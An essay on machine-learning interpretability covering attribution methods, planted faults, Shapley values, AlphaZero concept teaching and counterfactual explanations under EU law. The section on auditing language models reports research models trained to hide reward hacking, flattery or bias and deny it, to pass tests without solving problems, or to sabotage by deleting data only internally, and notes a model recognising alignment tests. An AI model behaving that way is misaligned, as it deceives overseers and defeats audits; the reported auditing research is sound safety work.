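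More test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed this fault, because the prediction was correct for patients who received intensive care. A doctor could have tested the network on patients with asthma, but only after thinking of asthma, and the idea of checking asthma came from reading the rule. This case strongly supports readable models in medicine, but gives weaker support to post-hoc methods, which played no part in the discovery.

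### Faults planted on purpose

Famous successes don't show how often explanations fail, because an engineer who looks at a heat map and misses a fault has nothing to report. Researchers can estimate this better by planting faults in models and checking how often explanations reveal them.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them. The researchers tested 15 attribution methods on this fault and also examined how attribution methods performed on three others.

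| Planted fault | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|
| Background that matches the label | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training pictures | They looked much the same whether a picture's label was right or wrong |
| Accidental reset of the network's upper layers | Several methods gave almost unchanged maps |
| Pictures of a kind the model was not trained on | Some maps looked normal, although the exact ranking of pixels differed |

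The failure on wrong labels is not very surprising. An attribution indicates which parts of a picture mattered, and the relevant part of a dog picture is probably the dog even if someone labelled it "bird". Data attribution seems better suited to this fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cites an experiment by Koh and Liang, who flipped 10% of the labels in a training set and showed that estimates of each example's influence could help find the flipped ones.

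Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate whether a company should sell models that identified dog breeds. Participants saw each model's predictions with attributions from one of three methods. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings for the three methods were 2, 2 and 3 out of 5, which suggests doubt but not firm rejection. Participants rejected the models with wrong labels or reset layers much more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong, which they could have seen without an explanation. People may rely on attributions more when they can't judge the predictions themselves, as most people can't with X-rays.

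These participants did not know what fault to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) focused on that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate bone age. Other versions of the experiment used a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images that the model had put in other categories, and counted the model as faulty only if more than 85% of those images moved to the category associated with the signal.

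When the tester knew about the tag and examined X-rays that had it, attributions highlighted it. They were much less reliable for the blur, even when the tester knew about it. When the tester examined only ordinary X-rays, the explanations gave no clear sign that the model relied on a tag. For attributions, this failure seems almost inevitable, since a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The horse tag was easier to find because the researchers looked at pictures that had it.

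Attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not rely on it. An engineer who trusted them could spend a week repairing a sound model. Covering the tag and rerunning the model would show within minutes whether the model relies on it, but an engineer would have to suspect the tag already to try this test.

The same researchers then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating of a faulty model was 3 out of 5 with each of the three types of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. With the warning, only one group rejected it, giving a median rating of 2. This group used a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept chosen by the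 user, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which concept to choose.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. That is plausible as a claim about how much information the explanations contain, but the padding on the aeroplane pictures shows that people can miss a fault even when the information is there.

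Professional experience may not solve this problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanation tools while misunderstanding and misusing them. An engineer who misunderstands a tool this way might accept a reassuring plot at step 3 and never reach the repair.

### Repairs guided by explanations

Explanations can also help repair a fault after an engineer has found it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews systems in which people correct a model by correcting its explanations. An early example, EluciDebug, sorted emails into categories such as work and personal. It showed users which words it relied on and how much weight it gave each one, and users could change those weights. If a misleading word caused the system to misfile a colleague's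 email about baseball, the user could reduce that word's weight. An ordinary system would only let the user relabel the email and hope that the model learned the right correction. EluciDebug helped people understand the system better and adapt it faster.

It had the advantage of a simple model whose weights people could read and edit. With a neural network, a user can mark the parts of a picture that should not matter, and the engineer can retrain the network with a penalty for attributions to those parts. If the attributions are unfaithful, however, the penalty could produce a better heat map while the network still relies on those parts. The engineer would still have to check by adding and removing the tag.

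A correct explanation can also lead to a poor repair. Suppose an engineer learns that the lender is refusing people because its software records payments late after bank holidays, and responds by lowering the penalty for a missed payment from 0.5 to 0.2. The original applicant, with an income of 30, now gets the loan. But so does someone with an income of 35 who really did miss two payments (1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0). Correcting the payment dates instead would help the first person and leave the second at 0.4, below the cut-off. Teso and colleagues recommend that systems show people the effects of their changes and make the changes easy to reverse, which would help an engineer notice the second approval and restore the old penalty.

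*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* describes a way to score explanations by how much debugging with them changes a model's test performance. This is closer to what engineers care about than a rating, but it needs test data without the fault. For example, a model that stopped using the tags might well have scored lower on the original horse pictures.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

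A fault in a language model may appear only in certain conversations, and the model may deny it if asked. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find such a fault. Four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it did so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Three of the teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

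This result is encouraging because the teams did not know the objective when they started. But the number of successful teams does not show which tools helped them succeed, and the organisers could not repeat the exercise with the same participants once those participants knew the objective. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* adds that audits take a lot of researchers' time and that it is hard to know whether an audit caught everything.

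To compare tools more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. These were some of the success rates:

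| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool chooses | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools test behaviour and need no access to the network's internals. Tools that read or changed the internals helped somewhat on the easiest models that resisted confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Trying to make models honest did harm, partly because the altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, which gave the agent false leads.

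Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the behavioural tools led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

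In another case, a model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. As in the experiments with people, relevant evidence was not enough to produce the right hypothesis.

These results don't show that internal tools are useless for auditing, because a more capable agent might have made better use of the clues. The researchers planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may make it easier to find than a fault that develops by itself. Behavioural tests were also far from sufficient. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

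Behavioural tests can also miss a fault if they don't include the situations that trigger it. In another exercise, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. These models misbehaved during use inside Anthropic but generally not elsewhere. An auditor who tested them only with ordinary customer requests could easily have concluded that they were safe.

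### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Direct comparisons on narrower tasks have also mostly favoured simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. They trained small classifiers on either a language model's raw internal activity or features that sparse autoencoders extracted from it. With plenty of balanced data, an engineer who tried every available method and kept whichever did best on a validation set would have chosen sparse autoencoders for 14 tasks, and having them as an option would have slightly lowered average performance. The results were similar when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

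Features with readable descriptions helped somewhat with repairs. For a classifier that detected the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance. It ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature about materials for scientific experiments last. Dropping the less relevant features improved performance on unfamiliar data in two of three tasks, though only by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also got promising results using sparse autoencoders to detect spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results.

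Changing a model's behaviour is a separate task. *AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a language model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder by fixing the activity of the relevant feature at a high value while the model writes. Another model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple alternatives, and asking the model to include the concept worked best.

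Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that sparse autoencoders can do better than this comparison suggests. They matched features with the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate strength for each feature. Sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute, but still did worse than prompting. The improvement suggests that some of the earlier failure came from poorly chosen features. But the new method needs labelled data, and it may do less well on a concept someone else picks, because only the best matches were kept.

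Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train language models to follow instructions. An engineer repairing a fault may not care about fairness, and would reasonably try a prompt first. But bringing baseball into a poem is easy to ask for in words. A prompt is less likely to help when part of the problem is how the model interprets the prompt, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its alignment tests and researchers intervened on its internal activity rather than relying on a prompt.

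## Explaining to learn about the world

A scientist may care about a model only because it has learned something about a subject, such as which patients develop a disease or which plans win at chess. Explaining the model is then a step towards understanding that subject, whereas an engineer repairing a model wants to understand the model itself.

Murdoch and colleagues (2019) cover both interests by defining interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about "relationships either contained in data or learned by the model". A preprint from earlier that year, *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), mentioned only relationships in the data. Under that definition, an engineer who discovered that a model had learned something the data did not support would not have extracted the kind of knowledge required.

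### Three criteria for a useful interpretation

Murdoch and colleagues propose three criteria for choosing an interpretation method:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the method captures the relationships the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into the problem they chose.

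Engineers and regulators mostly need descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness. Someone who wants to learn about borrowers also needs predictive accuracy. If a model predicts defaults little better than a coin toss, a lender learns almost nothing about who defaults from even a perfect description of it. High average accuracy is not enough either, because a model that works on patients from one hospital may fail at another.

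Murdoch and colleagues also warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes a lot when the data changes slightly. If the lender retrained its formula on a slightly different sample of borrowers and the penalty for a missed payment fell from 0.5 to 0.1, neither number would be a good guide to how much missed payments matter.

The criteria can conflict, as when a readable model predicts less accurately than an opaque one, but they don't have to. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) applies the same criteria to problems such as estimating cosmological parameters and classifying skin cancers, and includes cases where relevancy did not reduce predictive accuracy.

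### Knowledge of the model, the data and the world

A description of a model can support claims about the model, the data, or the world. Claims about the model concern what its output depends on. Claims about the data concern which features are associated in the records. Claims about the world concern cases outside the records and what would happen if somebody changed something.

The pneumonia model correctly linked asthma with fewer deaths in the records, but it was a poor guide to the world because asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

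The "scientific theory" of a model that Müller and colleagues propose is only about the model. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, has reached a certain age from its measurements. A theory of this classifier has to match its mistakes too, so if the classifier labels an old abalone as young, the theory must do the same. An auditor of the classifier needs such a theory, but a biologist would want one that gets the abalone's age right even when the classifier gets it wrong.

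### Two Shapley values for one refusal

It is often unclear which kind of knowledge a method provides. Shapley values, which scientists use widely, are a good example. The systematic review *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches for Forecasting and Predicting Air Pollution* found a Shapley-based tool in 46.4% of the studies it covered, more than any other interpretation method.

Suppose that the lender also records each applicant's rent, that rent is always a quarter of income, and that the formula ignores it. The average applicant has an income of 40 and pays 10 in rent, while the refused applicant has an income of 30 and pays 7.5. Suppose also that missed payments are unrelated to income, so we can leave them out. Income contributes 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 to the refused applicant's score, compared with 1.6 on average. The question is how much of this −0.4 gap to attribute to income and how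 much to rent.

A Shapley value averages over the orders in which the calculation can reveal the applicant's features. Two common ways to fill in the unrevealed features give different results.

The first way draws the missing feature from the whole population, regardless of any value already revealed. Revealing the rent never changes the expected score, because the formula doesn't use rent. Revealing the income lowers the expected score by 0.4 whether income comes first or second, so income gets −0.4 and rent gets 0.

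The second way draws the missing feature only from people who match the features revealed so far. Everyone who pays 7.5 in rent has an income of 30, so revealing the rent first lowers the expected score by 0.4, and revealing the income afterwards changes nothing. In the opposite order, income gets the whole −0.4 and rent gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets −0.2.

Researchers usually call these interventional and conditional Shapley values. To see what each describes, consider two other formulas that would give everyone the same score as the lender's:

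| Income part of the formula | Interventional: income, rent | Conditional: income, rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 × income | −0.4, 0 | −0.2, −0.2 |
| 0.16 × rent | 0, −0.4 | −0.2, −0.2 |
| 0.02 × income + 0.08 × rent | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 |

The interventional values differ between the three formulas, so they describe the model. The conditional values are the same for all three, because they depend only on the scores and on how income and rent vary together in the data.

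A regulator who wants to know whether the lender uses rent needs the interventional values. The conditional values could mislead the applicant into thinking that a low rent had counted against them and moving somewhere more expensive, which would not change the score. But the interventional values could mislead a researcher who wants to know which records carry information about repayment, because they give rent a zero even though rent predicts repayment exactly as well as income does.

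Neither calculation shows whether the applicant would be more likely to repay if they earned more. The lender's formula shows only how the score would change. Suppose that people with secure jobs tend to earn more, and that the security, not the income, helps them repay. Someone who raised their income from 30 to 37.5 through temporary weekend work would then get the loan without being any more likely to repay it.

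Murdoch and colleagues caution that interpretation techniques can't verify whether a relationship is causal. Researchers can use them to find possible causal relationships, but they then have to test these with methods designed for causal inference and, ideally, with experiments.

### Whether opacity is the main obstacle

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world with a neural network is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Many people think the obstacle is the network's opacity.

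The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation by placing two kinds of coin on a board and moving a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After several rounds, the board was segregated. This showed that mild individual preferences *could* produce segregation without institutional racism, but not that they had done so in any real city. Studies in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that they had.

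According to Sullivan, this evidence allowed the model to explain actual segregation, and more detail about how the model ran would not have helped. A programmer can write the model in any language, and the path of a particular coin makes no difference to the conclusion.

She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so the link is strong, although it holds mainly for white skin because most of the training pictures showed white skin.
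- Deep Patient predicts a range of diseases from medical records. It did badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because screening for diabetes is part of routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests didn't help to pick out who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes the link weaker.
- The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two people was gay with an accuracy of 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they also noted that it picked up on grooming and on conventions for dating-profile pictures, which have no connection with those hormones.

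People can learn a lot from the first network about its subject, less from the second and very little from the third. Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan attributes the difference to the link between each network and its subject.

This is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't. A comparison that holds opacity constant can't show the effect of changing it, and doctors might learn much more from Deep Patient if they could understand how it works. The analogy with Schelling is also imperfect, because nobody can state the rule that a large trained network follows. Schelling chose his rule and could state it in a sentence, so he could work out roughly what would happen if people's preferences changed.

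Opacity and link uncertainty are also hard to separate. Sullivan's argument against the third network relies on knowing that it responds to grooming, which is knowledge about the model. Without that knowledge, the developers could have claimed that the network responded only to the shape of the face, and critics would not have known which link to question.

Sullivan partly accepts this. She thinks scientists need to know in general terms how a model works, but can learn enough from saliency maps and similar tests. This seems too optimistic, given how often such maps failed to reveal planted faults to people who didn't know what to look for.

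Much of the disagreement depends on how much someone wants to understand. If a network can predict schizophrenia from medical records, the records contain some warning of it, and researchers have learned this without examining how the network works. They also know where to look next. To explain why people develop schizophrenia, they would have to find out which entries predict it and whether any of them reflects a cause. In another paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan suggests that models used in science work like highly idealised toy models. This suggestion fits the more modest kind of understanding better.

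### When a description of a model supports an inference

Scientists can link some descriptions of a model to the world more easily than others. Suppose the lender trains a second model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. If this model predicted as well as its inputs allowed, its output for each kind of borrower would equal the share of those borrowers who default. Scientists could then learn how much lower the default rate is at an income of 40 than at 30 by comparing the model's predicted rates at the two incomes.

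Other questions about the model have no such counterpart, for example what a particular neuron does, or how the model would treat someone with an income of 30 and a rent of 10 if no such person exists. Interventional Shapley values depend on combinations like this, so they can describe a formula accurately and still be a poor guide to borrowers.

Timo Freiesleben and colleagues develop this idea in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*. In their framework, scientists start from a question about the phenomenon and choose a description of the model that would answer it if the model were ideal. They then estimate how far off the answer might be, because the real model is imperfect and the data are limited.

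For example, the lender's second model might predict that 12% of borrowers with an income of 30 will default, and 8% of those with an income of 40. The lender could retrain it on several random samples of past borrowers. If the gap between the two predictions stayed between 3 and 5 percentage points, it would probably be real. If it ranged from −2 to 10, the lender would have learned very little. Even a stable gap would be only an association, and it might not hold for people the records leave out, such as those who recently moved to the country.

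This approach requires scientists to know what they want to ask. In exploratory work, they may not have the concepts they need to interpret the result. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes cases in which people can't translate a model's output into scientific concepts without theoretical assumptions about the subject the model was supposed to give insight into. Suppose a program sorts brain cells into twelve groups according to their activity. To say what the groups are, a neuroscientist needs a theory of cell types, which the program may have been meant to help develop. The paper argues that explanation methods are not well suited to solving this problem.

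### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

One way around the problem is to teach a new concept with examples instead of describing it. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

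McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many correspondences between the network's internal representations and concepts that chess players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that players did not yet have. They proceeded as follows:

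1. They selected positions from AlphaZero's games on which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and some weaker ones from its search. They recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, after each move.
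3. They looked for a short set of weights that would give the preferred continuation a higher score than the weaker ones. Each such set was a candidate concept.
4. They discarded candidates that they could not teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero.
5. They discarded candidates that did not seem new to people.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem. Write *z*⁺ₜ for the activity after move *t* of the preferred continuation, *z*⁻ₜ for the activity at the same point in a weaker one, and *v* for the weights:

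Minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. For example, if the preferred line produced the activity (5, 2, 1) and the weaker line (3, 2, 4), the weights (1, 0, 0) would score them 5 and 3. The real lists were far longer, with 16,384 numbers in one of the two layers the researchers focused on. All-zero weights would also satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin. For plans that work by *preventing* something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

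For step 4, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it had learned something specific to the concept. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

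For step 5, they checked whether they could reconstruct the weights better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. "New" here means poorly represented in the human games as AlphaZero's network encodes them, which doesn't prove that no player has ever had the idea.

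Four grandmasters, who had all held world championship titles, then took a test in three phases. They first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without labels or verbal explanations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
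|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Everyone improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. On this concept, the grandmaster went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

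Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but this standard error looks too small. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and declined on two. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for any results that fit this pattern and average 0.85. The gain could still be real, because if improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would improve only about 5% of the time.

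A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group for the grandmasters, although the researchers did compare their student networks with networks that had studied random positions. Studying any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves in the final phase. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they already search for such moves routinely.

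The test resembles a simulatability test, since the grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's choices in new positions. In most fields, getting better at predicting a model would not show that someone had learned about the world. Chess is unusual because the rules are completely known and AlphaZero's wins show that it plays well, so there is little link uncertainty. A player who finds more of its moves has probably learned something about chess, although the study did not check whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. A doctor who learned a new concept from Deep Patient in the same way would still need clinical evidence that acting on it helped patients.

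## Explaining to justify a decision

A scientist who studies a lender's model wants to know what it reveals about borrowers, while a refused applicant may want to know whether the lender was right to refuse. An account of how the decision came about doesn't settle that. People use the word "reason" both for a cause, which is a fact that helped produce the decision, and for a justification, which makes the decision right or at least permissible. Buchholz writes that counterfactual explanations justify an output by giving reasons for it, but the statement that a higher income would have brought approval gives only a cause.

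Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, similarly distinguish explanation from justification. In their account, an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification also shows why the decision is right and just. Reason-giving, as lawyers use the term, combines the two.

### One refusal and two letters

Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but takes a further 0.3 off the score of anyone who belongs to a certain religion. A member of that religion with an income of 30 and no missed payments scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the lender refuses the loan. This applicant also owes £15,000 on credit cards, which the formula does not include.

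The lender could truthfully write in its letter that it refused the loan because of the applicant's religion. That explanation would be faithful, since the applicant would have got the loan without the deduction for religion. But it wouldn't justify the refusal, and the applicant could use the letter as evidence in a complaint.

The lender could instead cite the credit card debt, which played no part in this decision. Many people would accept a debt of that size as a good reason to refuse, but an applicant who believed the letter, paid off the cards and applied again would score 0.9 again. The debt may show that refusing was a defensible outcome, but it doesn't answer a complaint of discrimination, because the complaint is about what the lender did with the applicant's religion.

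Which kind of account a person needs depends on what they want to do:

| What the person wants | Causes of the decision | Reasons that would make it right |
|---|---|---|
| To correct a wrong record | Needed | Not needed |
| To apply again and succeed | Needed | Not needed |
| To judge whether they could afford the loan | Not needed | Needed |
| To judge whether the refusal was fair | Needed | Needed |

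In the last case, the two accounts also have to be about the same rule. A true statement about the religious deduction and a sound argument about credit card debt would not justify the decision, because the argument defends a rule that the lender did not apply. Even someone who wants an explanation only as a mark of respect would presumably want the actual cause.

### Counterfactuals as a check

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) make the best-known proposal for explaining decisions to the people they affect. They give three aims: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a different result. They argue that counterfactual explanations serve all three without revealing how the model works inside. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the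 lender refused them because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered the loan if it had been £45,000.

Formally, the statement describes changing some variables while all the others stay constant. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, notes that such statements are always true of the model, because the method finds them by running the model. This is an important advantage over a surrogate, whose output may differ from the model's.

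There are usually many true statements of this kind, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one that changes the input least. They measure the change as follows:

Distance = sum over all features of (size of the change ÷ typical variation of that feature)

The "typical variation" is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose this is 10 for income and 1 for missed payments. For the original refused applicant, raising income from 30 to 37.5 is a change of 7.5 ÷ 10 = 0.75, and removing the missed payment is a change of 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so the method would select the higher income. If the deviation for income were 5, the income change would be 1.5 and the method would select removing the missed payment. The answer therefore depends on the other people in the data as well as on the applicant and the formula. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge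 that the closest change isn't always the most helpful, and recommend giving people several.

Counterfactuals can reveal that a decision was based on unacceptable grounds. In one test, researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for changes to each of five students' data that would make the prediction average. For both Black students, the changes included being white, which showed that the network used race.

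The three white students' counterfactuals did not mention race, however, so none of them could have learned this from their own explanation. The person harmed by the unacceptable ground can also miss it. The second lender could tell the applicant with a score of 0.9 that they would have been approved with an income of 32.5. This is true, since 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, but it does not reveal the deduction. A counterfactual can show that a factor mattered, but a factor's absence from it is not evidence that the factor didn't matter.

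### Counterfactuals as grounds for a complaint

Someone who wants to contest a decision can dispute the facts in the record or the rule that the lender applied to them. Counterfactuals are much more useful for disputing the facts. Wachter and colleagues point out that a company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, who would have to check them all if they didn't know which ones influenced the decision. If a counterfactual mentions income, the applicant knows to check the income record. It is much less useful for disputing the rule, because it doesn't show how the lender treats other people or why.

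How much an explanation helps also depends on how the lender handles the complaint. Wachter and colleagues distinguish several possibilities. If a staff member ignores the model and decides the case afresh, explaining the model's decision will make little practical difference. If staff correct the data and rerun the model, or weigh its output against the applicant's objections, it helps to know which inputs mattered.

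### Counterfactuals as advice

An applicant who knows what would have changed the decision may still not know what to do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that changing one input in the real world often changes others. If the inputs are independent, the applicant only has to add the stated amount to each one. Karimi and colleagues think this simplest case, which *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) also takes as its starting point, is rarely realistic.

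One consequence is that the recommended change may be larger than necessary. In their example, a lender adds a person's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches $200,000. Counterfactuals would recommend raising the salary by $25,000, to $100,000, or the balance by $5,000, to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a salary rise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000.

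The advice can also fail. Suppose the original refused applicant, with an income of 30 and one missed payment, learns that an income of 37.5 would have been enough and moves to a job that pays exactly that. The new employer pays a month in arrears, so the applicant runs short of money and misses another payment. Their score is now 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, down from 0.7, and they would need an income of 50 to get the loan. The counterfactual was true, but it assumed the payment record would stay the same.

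Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, a person who acts only on the stated inputs is guaranteed to reach the situation described only if those inputs don't affect any others. Otherwise, the person has to hold the others steady, for example by borrowing from relatives to cover the month without pay, and the counterfactual doesn't include this effort. They propose searching for the set of *actions* that takes the least effort, accounting for the actions' effects on other inputs.

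This is a better definition of good advice, but it requires a causal model of the applicant's life, and their method assumes that this model is complete. Wachter and colleagues had already conceded that a change of career might undermine their advice. They defended leaving causes out partly because accurate causal models are hard to build, and partly because counterfactuals can be used to find errors in data. The second reason is a good one. A clerk who mistypes an income doesn't cause anyone to miss a payment, so it makes sense to treat errors as independent when correcting a record, though the same assumption is unreasonable when planning a career.

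Wachter and colleagues also suggest that a lender could promise to approve the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set period. This would protect the applicant if the lender raised its cut-off in the meantime. The promise should include what must stay the same, such as the applicant's number of missed payments.

### What lenders have to tell applicants

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the regulation allows such decisions for a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, express a view and contest the decision. The regulation also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that this did not include an explanation of a specific decision.

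The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. A legal blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), notes that her credit score was in fact good.

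The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The person can require an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The word "actually" excludes the letter about credit card debt. Publishing a complicated formula would not be enough either. The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

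The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides how and why the data is processed. Both a credit agency and the company that refuses the customer can be controllers. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling, an agency's score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a controller that considers the information a trade secret must inform an authority or court rather than simply withhold it. The authority or court then balances the interests involved.

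Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems that score people's creditworthiness. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

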